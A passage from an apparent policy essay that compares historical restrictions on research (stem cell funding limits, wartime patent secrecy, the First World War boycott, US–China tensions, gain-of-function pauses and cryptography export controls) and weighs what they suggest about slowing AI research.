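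The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after Thomson's discovery, and the great majority of the decade's papers appeared after the American recovery had begun. A severe shortfall in the early years therefore hardly changes the decade's total.

But the restriction did change where people did the research. Five states, including California and Massachusetts, began funding it in 2005 or 2006, and from about 2007 they pulled far ahead of states that offered no funding. California alone produced 30% of the American papers. Almost 30% of American papers had a foreign co-author. Between 2002 and 2010, American stem cell researchers worked with partners in countries with permissive rules 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones. In the comparison fields, the ratio was 1.5.

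American restraint also encouraged competitors. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people working in regenerative medicine called it a strategic field to enter because countries such as the United States were reluctant to pursue it. This somewhat supports the objection that rivals will treat one country's restraint as an opportunity.

The same study also covers policies closer to a research ban. Ten countries, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy, had what Vakili and colleagues class as constrained policies, which typically made research on human embryonic stem cells illegal. Over the whole decade, these countries produced only 11% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of other stem cell papers and 25% of papers on RNA interference. That is less than half of what their share of papers in neighbouring fields would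 predict.

That comparison is rougher than the one for the United States. Vakili and colleagues gave each country a single label for the whole period, although some changed their rules, and a few of these countries may have avoided the research for cultural reasons anyway. Germany allowed work on existing cell lines, so its law was not a complete ban. Countries with permissive rules produced 54% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 43% of other stem cell papers, so at least some of the research missing from restrictive countries probably took place there.

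### Patents under wartime secrecy

A secrecy order leaves an inventor free to keep working but stops everyone else from learning about the invention. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued more than 11,000 of these orders, covering about one in 25 patent applications. They were far more common in some fields, reaching 61% of radar applications in the peak year. An inventor who received an order got no patent, had no right of appeal, and could go to prison for up to two years for disclosing the invention. In November 1945 the Patent Office lifted almost all the remaining orders at once.

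In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this sudden end to study the orders' effects. He first tested whether the orders had kept the technology out of view. He listed 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a patent filed during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. "Radar", for example, first appeared in a title in 1942. He then tracked how often these words appeared each year in the text of non-secret patents and in the millions of books scanned by Google.

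Until 1945, words from secret patents followed the same trend as words from ordinary ones. In 1945, the use of words from secret patents jumped, and it stayed higher until at least 1955. In the book data, he found no such jump for words from patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left public. The orders therefore seem to have reduced how much was printed about the secret inventions.

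The test can't show whether enemy governments or well-connected engineers knew about the inventions, because neither would have written about them in a book. Besides issuing secrecy orders, the government classified its own wartime projects, which probably explains some of the inventions' absence from books before 1945.

Gross then measured how much later invention the secrecy had prevented. Most orders ended together, so an invention filed in 1940 had usually stayed secret for years and one filed in 1945 only for months. He compared how often later patents cited these inventions and ordinary patents of the same type and year. He used the differences in how long inventions stayed secret because officials had picked out the more important ones, which would have skewed a simple comparison of secret and public patents.

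For firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive any later citations than those filed in 1940, and received roughly 1.65 times as many citations. The difference came mainly from inventions three or four years later and then faded. Gross describes this as a lost generation of follow-on invention, though inventors did eventually build on the hidden work.

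He found no such loss for firms with government research contracts, possibly because contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention with trusted partners. The main weakness of these results is that they leave out follow-up work from before 1947, when the Patent Office began printing citations. However, this gap should affect secret and public patents of the same age similarly.

The orders had a longer effect on what firms chose to work on. Gross studied firms that had patented in a technology before the war. Allowing for their pre-war records, he estimates that firms whose wartime applications in that technology had all become secret were about 30 percentage points less likely to patent in it in 1951–1955 than firms with almost no secret applications. In 1956–1960 the gap was still about 25 points. Small firms reacted most strongly, and government contractors showed no clear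 change.

Some of these firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross thinks they more likely did less research, because a switch to trade secrets should have been more common among large firms. The end of the war could also explain part of the shift, since the firms with the most secret patents probably did the most military work, and demand for that work fell in 1945. Congress permanently authorized secrecy orders in 1951, so firms still had a reason to avoid sensitive fields.

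Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents and found almost none from secret patents in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949, terms from secret patents appeared as often as terms from other patents. The overall harm to the country is hard to estimate. The technologies with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, which suggests that the harm was limited, but Gross had no good comparison group for testing this.

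### The First World War and the boycott of German science

The First World War cut off contact between scientists far more thoroughly than any funding rule has. German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and the war separated them from colleagues in Britain, France and eventually the United States. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its former allies until 1926.

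Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured how the First World War disrupted scientific exchange, partly by using the entry stamps that Harvard's librarians put on journals. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. Organisers barred Germans from every international conference in 1919 and from about half as late as 1925.

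Citations to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from home. Scientists kept citing their enemies' older work, so the drop was probably due to not knowing about the new research rather than to spite.

Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. The scientists affected were those who had depended on the other side's best work. Before the First World War, 32% of American biochemists' citations to frontier research went to the enemy side, mostly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. The study estimates that, after 1914, the biochemists published 33% fewer papers a year compared with the biologists.

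They defined frontier research as the most cited 1% of papers in leading journals. When they widened the definition to the top 3%, the estimated loss for the same degree of dependence fell by more than half, and for the top 5% it fell by more than three quarters. Most of the harm therefore came from missing the very best papers. Productive scientists also lost far more than their less productive colleagues. Scientists who had depended on the enemy's frontier research also wrote fewer papers of Nobel standard and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

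War disrupts science in many other ways, so Iaria and colleagues compared scientists in the same field, on the same side and in the same year. They also allowed for each country's war deaths and left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. The effect remained each time. The boycott is still hard to separate from the war that preceded it, so the result can't show what a boycott would do in peacetime.

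The affected scientists had not caught up by 1930, four years after the boycott ended. But the study covers only people who already held university posts in 1914. Younger scientists may have rebuilt the connections faster, so the fields may have recovered sooner than these individuals did.

### US–China tension since 2016

American and Chinese scientists have experienced a much milder version of this. In most cases they could still legally work together, but doing so became riskier from about 2016. In November 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to investigations of scientists of Chinese descent. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, also investigated foreign influence on scientists' work.

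In *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues studied over 113,000 scientists in the United States between 2015 and 2021, comparing those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. The scientists with collaborators in China became less productive, especially after accounting for citations. ABC 17 News reported that the impact of their work, measured by citations, fell by 10%. Jia and colleagues write only that this decline coincided with the investigations. Their caution seems right, because the data include the first two years of the pandemic, which may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries.

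*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) avoided some of this problem by starting from 2016. It compared scientists in the United States whose names suggested Chinese ancestry with similar scientists whose names did not. The scientists with Chinese names published 2–6% less after 2016, and the rate at which they stopped publishing rose by 7%. Names are an imperfect guide to ancestry, and some of those who stopped may have taken jobs in industry.

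Graduate students reacted more strongly than established scientists. Between 2016 and 2019, students of Chinese ancestry became 15% less likely than other students to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did enter became 4% less likely to stay in the United States afterwards. More of them chose other English-speaking countries. Students of Chinese ancestry who weren't from China reacted similarly, which points to hostility rather than visa rules as a cause. In a 2021 survey that Flynn and colleagues cite, about half of scientists of Chinese descent reported considerable fear of surveillance by the American government, compared with 12% of other scientists.

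The China Initiative hurt the quality of research in China more than the quantity. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) compared researchers in China who had often worked with Americans with otherwise similar researchers who had often worked with Europeans. After the initiative began, those with American ties published only slightly fewer papers, but their work received far fewer citations and fewer of their papers appeared in top journals. The most productive researchers were hurt most, as they had been after 1914.

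Flynn and colleagues found that Chinese scientists also cited American research less after 2016. Relative to references to British papers, the share of their references that went to American work fell by 4–7%, and by 10–12% for recent work. American scientists cited Chinese research as much as before. The study found no clear difference in the number of papers between Chinese scientists who had relied on American work and those who had relied on British work. This is consistent with the fall in quality that Aghion and colleagues found, because a count of papers doesn't measure quality.

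The United States and China may both have lost ground to the rest of the world. Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, which summarizes work by Jia and colleagues, reports that both published less than other countries in 2019 and 2020 in the fields that the NIH investigations affected most. But these losses are small compared with the growth of Chinese science. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian think tank ASPI, puts China's share of research on 74 critical technologies at nearly 40%, up from 13% in 2005.

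### How large the effects were and how long they lasted

The studies measure different things, so the percentages in this table are only roughly comparable.

| Restriction | Comparison | Measured fall | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on stem cell funding | American and foreign research, relative to RNA interference | 59% at its worst | Undetectable by 2007 |
| Other countries' limits on stem cell research | Their share of papers in related fields | 56–61% | Total for 1999–2010 |
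| Wartime patent secrecy | Inventions kept secret for years and for months | About 40% fewer citations | Three to four years for follow-on work, and until at least 1960 for firms' choice of field |
| First World War and boycott | American biochemists and biologists | 33% | Until at least 1930 |
| US–China tension | Scientists in the US with and without Chinese names | 2–6% | From 2016 |

Restrictions can reduce research by a third or more, even when much of the work remains legal. A fall of this size would not slow AI very much by itself, though supporters of a ban on AI research can fairly argue that a stricter rule would do more. Suppose a restriction cut the rate of algorithmic progress by 40%, a little more than the average shortfall in American stem cell research. If algorithms would otherwise improve threefold a year and spending on chips keeps rising, a hundredfold gain in effective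 compute would take 2.0 years instead of 1.7. On a fixed budget, it would take 4.4 years instead of 3.1. A 5% slowdown, about what Flynn and colleagues measured, would add only two weeks if spending keeps rising.

Those figures are based on the assumption that research slows by 40% worldwide. The stem cell estimate is only for the United States, which produced about half of the papers that built on the founding discoveries before 2001. If no work had moved abroad, a 40% fall in American output would have reduced worldwide output by about 20%. Some work did move, so the worldwide fall was probably smaller.

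The effects seem to have lasted longer when people changed direction because of the restriction than when they found a way around it. Stem cell researchers wanted to continue and needed only money, so their work recovered within about six years. Many of the firms that received secrecy orders moved into other technologies and didn't return when the orders ended. A long ban on AI research might have a similarly lasting effect if researchers retrained and companies closed their teams.

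These cases are also some evidence against the worst case for overhang, in which developers make up all the lost ground within a year of a ban ending. Research did not leap ahead in any of them once the restriction eased. American stem cell research returned gradually to its expected level, and the scientists cut off by the boycott did not catch up during the study. However, none of these fields had a growing stock of computing power for researchers to use when they returned.

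### What carries over to AI

Private money matters much more in AI than it did in stem cell research. American universities withstood the stem cell funding limits because donors could replace tens of millions of dollars. Leading AI companies pay for their own research, so a funding restriction would mostly affect universities, and if the stem cell pattern held, the less wealthy ones would suffer most. Furman and colleagues warn that private donors may only be able to fill the gap in small fields, so academic AI research that needs large amounts of compute might not recover as stem cell research did.

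The better precedents for AI are therefore rules that also covered privately funded research, such as the stem cell laws in restrictive countries and the wartime secrecy orders. Even these differ from AI. Stem cell research in 2001 was years away from profitable treatments, while AI companies already earn large revenues from their models, so they would have more reason to lobby against a ban, evade it or move.

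Secrecy orders hurt inventors partly by stopping them from selling their inventions. Under a rule against publishing AI methods, companies could still sell access to their models, so they would have much less reason to leave the field, and the long shift that Gross found in firms' patenting probably wouldn't occur. Such a rule is more likely to reduce follow-on work, as the secrecy orders did, at least where laboratories still publish. Gross's result for government contractors suggests that a licensing system that let approved companies share results with one another would mainly slow the companies outside it.

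The finding about the top 1% of papers is more encouraging for supporters of publication limits. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains in language models up to 2023 to two innovations. If AI progress depends on so few ideas, a rule that kept only the most important ones from spreading might slow other developers considerably and leave ordinary research alone. But officials would struggle to recognise those ideas in time. Iaria and colleagues identified the top 1% from a century of later citations, whereas an official would have had to pick out the transformer paper in 2017, before anyone had built on it.

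Because training compute grows fivefold a year, AI developers can train a larger model with last year's methods. Biochemists who lost touch with German research and stem cell scientists who lost their grants had no equivalent way to make progress. A given fall in research would therefore slow AI less than it slowed those fields, unless a hardware control also stopped the growth in compute.

Measures aimed at people may also act too slowly. The 15% fall in Chinese students' enrolment could weaken American science for decades, but a doctorate usually takes about five years, so little of the loss would have shown up in research by 2019. Rules that discourage foreign students would do little to slow AI over the next two or three years, and students who went elsewhere could do the same research there.

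An international treaty could have a larger effect than these studies suggest, because it could remove the alternatives that researchers used. American stem cell scientists turned to private donors, willing states and foreign partners. A treaty covering both private and public research in all the leading AI countries would leave few such options. If only one country banned the research, or if a major AI power refused to join the treaty, researchers could still work with partners abroad. In the stem cell case, those partnerships were back to normal within a year.

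## The pauses on gain-of-function research

Since 2012, scientists and American officials have tried several times to stop gain-of-function experiments on viruses and other microbes. These attempts are among the closest precedents for a ban on a specific area of AI research, because they targeted the research itself.

Gain-of-function research changes a microbe so that it can do something new or better. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* uses the term for any genetic mutation with that result, which includes a lot of ordinary biology. Even adapting flu strains to grow well in eggs, a routine step in making the yearly vaccine, may count, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*. The dispute is about a much smaller set of experiments that could make a disease deadlier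 or more contagious. Scientists do them to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

### The bird flu papers and the 2012 moratorium

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers on forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days while governments decided what to do, but the pause lasted about a year.

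The attempt to withhold the details failed much sooner. The board reversed its advice after reading revised versions, and both papers appeared in full by mid-2012. One difficulty was that nobody had a workable way to give the details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before publishing, then granted it. Grace's proposal for AI, in which a journal confirms a result but holds back the method, would also need somebody to decide who may see the method.

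The voluntary pause probably held because few laboratories could do the experiments and the people who ran them had signed. The signatories came from several countries, so the work also had no obvious place to move. But they had agreed only to a temporary pause, and research resumed in 2013 after governments had settled their rules.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In October 2014, after safety lapses with anthrax and smallpox at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The pause ended in December 2017.

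Other work never stopped, because officials decided that the pause didn't cover it. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes one such decision. In mid-2016, an informal committee of NIH scientists discussed whether a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology needed stricter scrutiny, and let it go ahead without any. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group that criticizes this research, so its reading of the emails isn't neutral. Still, the case shows how much depended on a few officials judging an experiment before anyone had run it. It also shows that the United States was already funding work in foreign laboratories, which makes it hard to say what "moving abroad" would mean in this field.

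### How much research the 2014 pause prevented

A difference-in-differences study of the pause would need a similar field that the pause didn't affect. Loss-of-function research, which weakens a microbe to learn what its parts do, is similar, but a pause on gain-of-function research would disrupt it too. CSET mapped both kinds by combining machine learning with expert review, and found about 7,000 papers published between 2000 and mid-2022. The two kinds often appear in the same paper and use the same experimental procedures, so comparing them would understate the damage. Comparing American with foreign laboratories would have a similar problem, because they collaborate so often.

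CSET's total averages about 310 papers a year worldwide. If each of the 11 projects without an exemption would have produced two relevant papers a year, the pause prevented about 22 papers a year, or 7% of that total. Two papers per project is a guess, and some of the halted projects may have kept publishing on other questions. CSET also counted far more kinds of work than the pause covered, so the loss among the experiments that most worried officials could have been much larger than 7%. Most likely the pause sharply reduced a small group of experiments and barely affected disease research as a whole.

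Researchers with American affiliations contributed to about half of the papers that CSET found. Even if an American ban had ended all of that work and nobody abroad had taken it up, roughly half of the literature would have been unaffected. American funding rules could reach somewhat further, because some foreign laboratories depend on American grants. CSET's figure is an average over more than two decades, so it doesn't show whether research moved to other countries after 2014.

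### The review system that replaced the pause

When the pause ended, the US health department began reviewing experiments that might create or strengthen a virus capable of causing a pandemic. A project could go ahead if the reviewers judged that its benefits justified its risks. By 2020 the only publicly known reviews were of Fouchier's and Kawaoka's bird flu research, and both were held in private. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic, suspected that NIH was nullifying the policy by not sending projects for review.

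Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH science policy official, was more favourable, telling the Senate that the American framework was imperfect but arguably the world's most rigorous oversight system for this research (Wolinetz, 2024). Ebright and Wolinetz could both be right, because strict rules have little effect on projects that nobody refers for review.

In 2024 the government wrote a broader policy. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that it "vastly expands" the microbes, toxins and types of experiment that needed review. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Donald Trump issued an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, so universities never found out how heavy the burden would be. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was then unclear whether the older rules still applied.

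### The 2025 suspensions and tuberculosis

The replacement was due in early September 2025 but did not arrive until July 2026. In the meantime, the order required agencies to suspend research that might fall under a definition they had barely begun to interpret. In June 2025, NIH announced that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in "countries of concern" or countries without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest.

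NIH staff and leadership disagreed over which projects qualified. Staff at the agency's infectious disease institute listed projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged did not. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for suspension, so the agency paused projects that its own specialists considered outside the ban. In a statement that OncoDaily reposted as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called the removals inappropriate.

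Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them concerning tuberculosis. It also reported that Memoli had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension in a letter to the White House. The number of affected awards might have been around 40 or more than 210, depending on how officials read the definition.

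Some of the suspended projects studied tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a sudden, dangerous outbreak. Others studied the antibodies that people produce against deadly viruses, without using the viruses directly. *Science* magazine reported both points in an article that appeared in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Some tuberculosis research may need checking, since a treatment-resistant strain would seriously endanger laboratory staff and their contacts. That risk would justify examining individual experiments, but NIH was still holding about 40 projects more than a year later.

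The American Society for Microbiology led a letter of protest in July 2025. The society argued that the suspended research already received close scrutiny and that stopping it would delay new tests and treatments for infectious diseases.

### What the 2026 policy bans

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces case-by-case approval of the riskiest work with a ban on federal funding. An experiment is banned if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and if the result could seriously harm society. In general terms, the outcomes are:

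- a more harmful microbe or toxin
- weaker immunity or less effective vaccines against it
- resistance to treatment, or an ability to escape detection
- greater stability or easier spread
- a change in the species or tissues that it can infect
- people, animals or plants that are more susceptible to it
- the return of an extinct or eradicated microbe.

The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus, whereas these outcomes apply to any microbe or toxin that can cause harm. The first outcome also covers "mirror" organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Nobody has made one, so this part of the policy is a rare example of officials trying to stop a line of research before it produces anything. *Science* reported in the article on 虎嗅网 that researchers disagree about whether a ban is premature.

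A second category covers research that could lead to one of the seven outcomes. An independent board must review proposals in this category and confirm that the work doesn't meet the definition of dangerous research. The lead scientist has to judge which category applies before applying for funding, keep checking throughout the project, and report within 24 hours if the work may have crossed into the banned category. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report an unexpected result can lose its current funding and its eligibility for new grants for up to five years. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that their work was outside the rules.

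Privately funded experiments remain legal, because a ban on them would need a new law, so a company with its own laboratory could continue most of the work that a university must stop. Universities that receive federal money must report their privately funded experiments to the government every year. Scientists may also keep designing new microbes on a computer, unless a partner from a country or institution of concern is involved. They need approval to build those microbes with federal money. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of federal agencies will monitor the use of AI in biology instead of banning funds for it.

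The policy restricts scientists from taking their federal grants abroad. It bars funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, including China, and requires checks on laboratories elsewhere. Foreign governments can still fund any research they choose, and the policy only encourages a worldwide halt. It is too early to know whether any work has moved as a result.

### Did the policy take effect in November?

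CIDRAP and Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) both gave mid-November 2026 as the policy's starting date. Agencies had until then, 120 days after the policy was issued on July 20, to tell universities how to comply. NIH appears to have missed that deadline. On November 24, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory news, still had the policy under future changes and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. The list may have been slightly out of date, since its newest entry was from November 16.

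NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's notice to scientists, keeps the suspended projects on hold until its own requirements are in place. Until then, the new board can't clear the tuberculosis and antibody studies that don't belong in the banned category. Administrative delay has therefore lengthened the restriction for the projects with the best claim to an exemption.

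### The case for a ban and the microbiologists' reply

Supporters of the ban argue that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic and kill people all over the world who never agreed to the risk. In their view, only large benefits could justify even a small chance of that, and they doubt that such benefits exist. U.S. Right to Know points out that the government's biosecurity advisers described the value of the riskiest work mainly in terms of what it might make possible in future. Supporters can also point to the earlier rules, under which a funding agency often decided for itself whether a project needed outside review. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued that under the new policy agencies would no longer assess their own work. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he said that the banned research could "significantly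 endanger American lives".

Microbiologists reply that the ban is itself dangerous. ASM said publicly that shutting down such broadly defined categories of research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that he would rather see investment in safer facilities and better training than a ban on research to detect and treat disease. CSET's data give this argument some support, since about 24% of the papers it found concerned vaccine development, and the most-studied microbes cause a great deal of illness.

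Those figures don't show how many vaccines needed the most dangerous experiments, which is what the two sides disagree about. A ban on a few experiments with potential pandemic viruses could do more good than harm even if most gain-of-function research is useful. The suspensions are much harder to defend this way, because many of them applied to work that had little chance of causing a pandemic.

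Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist, has long wanted tighter rules for this research, yet he told *Science* that the new policy could be either too lax or too strict. He and Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, both worry that uncertainty will keep scientists away from experiments with almost no risk. Gronvall also said that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. That intention is hard to prove, but the policy gives scientists a clear incentive to drop even harmless experiments, because they could lose five years of funding for wrongly calling an experiment safe and face no penalty for abandoning a harmless one.

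Restrictions have already spread to related research. In October 2026, NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but barred it from hunting for new viruses in wild animals. Researchers complained that the ban conflicted with the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Collecting natural viruses is different from altering them, but people who worry about laboratory escapes have reasons to oppose both. Nobody yet knows how many scientists will leave these fields. Wartime secrecy orders pushed some firms out of the affected technologies for a decade or more, so these restrictions could plausibly have a lasting effect too.

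### Why "AI capabilities research" would be hard to define

A ban on research that makes AI more capable would face the same difficulties. CSET warns that scientists can't always predict whether an experiment will make a microbe more or less dangerous, and AI researchers often can't predict whether a change will improve a model. Multi-query attention looked unremarkable in 2019 and became valuable only when models grew. A rule based on expected results would probably have allowed it, while stopping many ideas that looked promising but didn't work.

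Work on AI capabilities and AI safety also parallels gain- and loss-of-function research. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, safety researchers may have to train it to use its abilities more fully. A method that stops a model from inventing facts makes it safer to rely on and more useful to its developer. Regulators could exempt safety research, but laboratories would then have good reason to describe their ordinary work as safety research.

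Lawmakers could name particular methods instead, much as the 2014 pause named particular viruses. Researchers would know which methods were covered, but the list would soon go out of date. A bill published by the Office of Rep. Morgan Griffith addresses this problem for microbes by listing more than a dozen kinds of experiment and letting a board add others by majority vote. A similar board for AI could add new methods quickly, but it would first have to learn of them, and companies might keep them secret.

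Fear of breaking a vague rule would stop more research than the rule names, which might appeal to someone who wants to slow AI. But university scientists and small safety groups would probably give up borderline projects sooner than a large company with lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, so the rule could slow safety research more than the work it was meant to stop.

The pathogen policy can rely on loose wording partly because a government has wide freedom to choose what it funds. The leading AI companies don't need government grants, so a ban would have to threaten them with fines or prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. A ban on AI capabilities research would therefore need a clearer definition than officials have produced for gain-of-function research in more than a decade.

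## Controls on cryptography research and exports

Cryptography, the science of codes, is easier to define than gain-of-function research, and US rules on it covered private companies as well as scientists with federal grants. From the 1970s until 2000, the US government tried to influence what researchers published about codes and to stop exports of strong encryption products. The limits on publication achieved very little, but the export controls probably delayed the use of strong encryption for years.

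Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Computers store a key as a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Until the 1970s, the sender and receiver needed the same key and had to exchange it in secret first. Public-key cryptography removes the need for that exchange. *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* compares it to a padlock that Bob leaves at every post office. Anyone can lock a box with it, but only Bob has the key. In practice, the padlock and key are two mathematically related numbers, one public and one private. In RSA, the best-known method, an attacker who could split a large public number into its prime factors could work out the private key, so the public number has to be hundreds or thousands of bits long.

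### How long a secret discovery stayed secret

British government mathematicians discovered public-key cryptography before any academic did. James Ellis, who worked at the intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed the idea in about 1970 but couldn't find the mathematics to make it practical. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson each found a workable method a few years later, according to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. American academics then made the same discoveries independently.

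| Discovery | At GCHQ | By academics | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, about 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
| RSA, or something very close to it | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| A way to agree on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

GCHQ disclosed none of this until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman knew nothing of the British work when they published theirs, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Ellis explained in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that most scientists want to publish first, but cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible.

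Secrecy therefore kept working methods from the public for only two to four years, even though very few people were looking for them. The field still had only a few dozen researchers in 1982 (Wallerstein, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, 1982). A popular field like AI has far more people who might rediscover a secret method, so the delay could well be shorter.

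But some secrets lasted much longer. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA) suggested changes to DES, a new federal encryption standard. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that some of the changes seem to have protected DES against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that few people then knew about. Academics first described the attack publicly in about 1990, some 13 years after DES became a standard. Famous cases of rediscovery are also a poor guide to how long rediscovery usually takes, because a secret that nobody has rediscovered tends to stay unknown.

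### The NSA's attempts to limit academic research

The NSA first tried to control cryptography research through funding. In 1975 it claimed that it alone had the authority to fund such research, according to Pierce (1984) in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*. Lawyers at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic science, found no basis for this claim. The foundation agreed to send the NSA grant proposals for comment but kept the right to ignore its advice.

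In 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, warning that presenting cryptography papers at a symposium it was planning might break arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, and the NSA's director later denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work. The IEEE held the symposium anyway and the government did nothing, but the letter frightened some participants. Stanford's lawyers told one graduate student that the university would pay for a professor's legal defence but might not pay for a student's, so the student's supervisor presented the paper.

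The government also used secrecy orders, which had hidden thousands of patents during the Second World War. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received an order for a cheap voice scrambler. Both cases caused a public outcry, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June and the engineers' in October.

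At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education then set up a group to find a compromise. The group considered making researchers submit all papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication, but chose a voluntary scheme. Authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and could ignore any changes the NSA requested. Davida cast the group's only vote against the scheme because he feared it would become compulsory.

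By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It objected to two, and both times it reached an agreement with everyone involved. The scheme was still running in 1996, when the National Research Council reported that the NSA had asked for only a few changes and that academic research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm. Pierce wrote that researchers had all but ignored the scheme. That was probably an exaggeration, since the field published fewer than 100 papers a year.

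The review scheme came too late to have much effect, because the most important methods had already been published. The NSA worried that another "blockbuster" paper might be published, and it could not have stopped one under a voluntary scheme. Legal threats could work better. In August 1982, government departments used the arms export rules to force the organisers of an optical engineering conference in San Diego to withdraw more than 100 unclassified papers.

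### The munitions rules and the 40-bit limit

The government had more power over companies, because they needed its permission to sell their products abroad. The State Department treated encryption as a munition, and until 1983 every export required its own licence. Officials gradually made exceptions, including for products that banks used to transfer money. In 1992 they agreed with the Software Publishers Association, an industry group, that mass-market programs could qualify for easier treatment if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. They also capped the public keys in these programs at 512 bits. The National Research Council could find no technical reason for choosing 40 bits and thought the number was probably a political compromise.

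Software was very hard to keep inside the country. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong public-key encryption. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. The export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters later took its code to Europe on paper and scanned it.

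At the end of 1996, the government moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to a list of civilian goods that the Commerce Department managed. Strong encryption products still needed an export licence. For two years, companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a user's key. The government dropped that condition at the end of 1998. The software industry kept lobbying against the rules, and in January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed them to let companies sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a government review. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) explains that the government still required reports on exports and could still review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and countries of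 concern.

### How faster hardware undid a fixed limit

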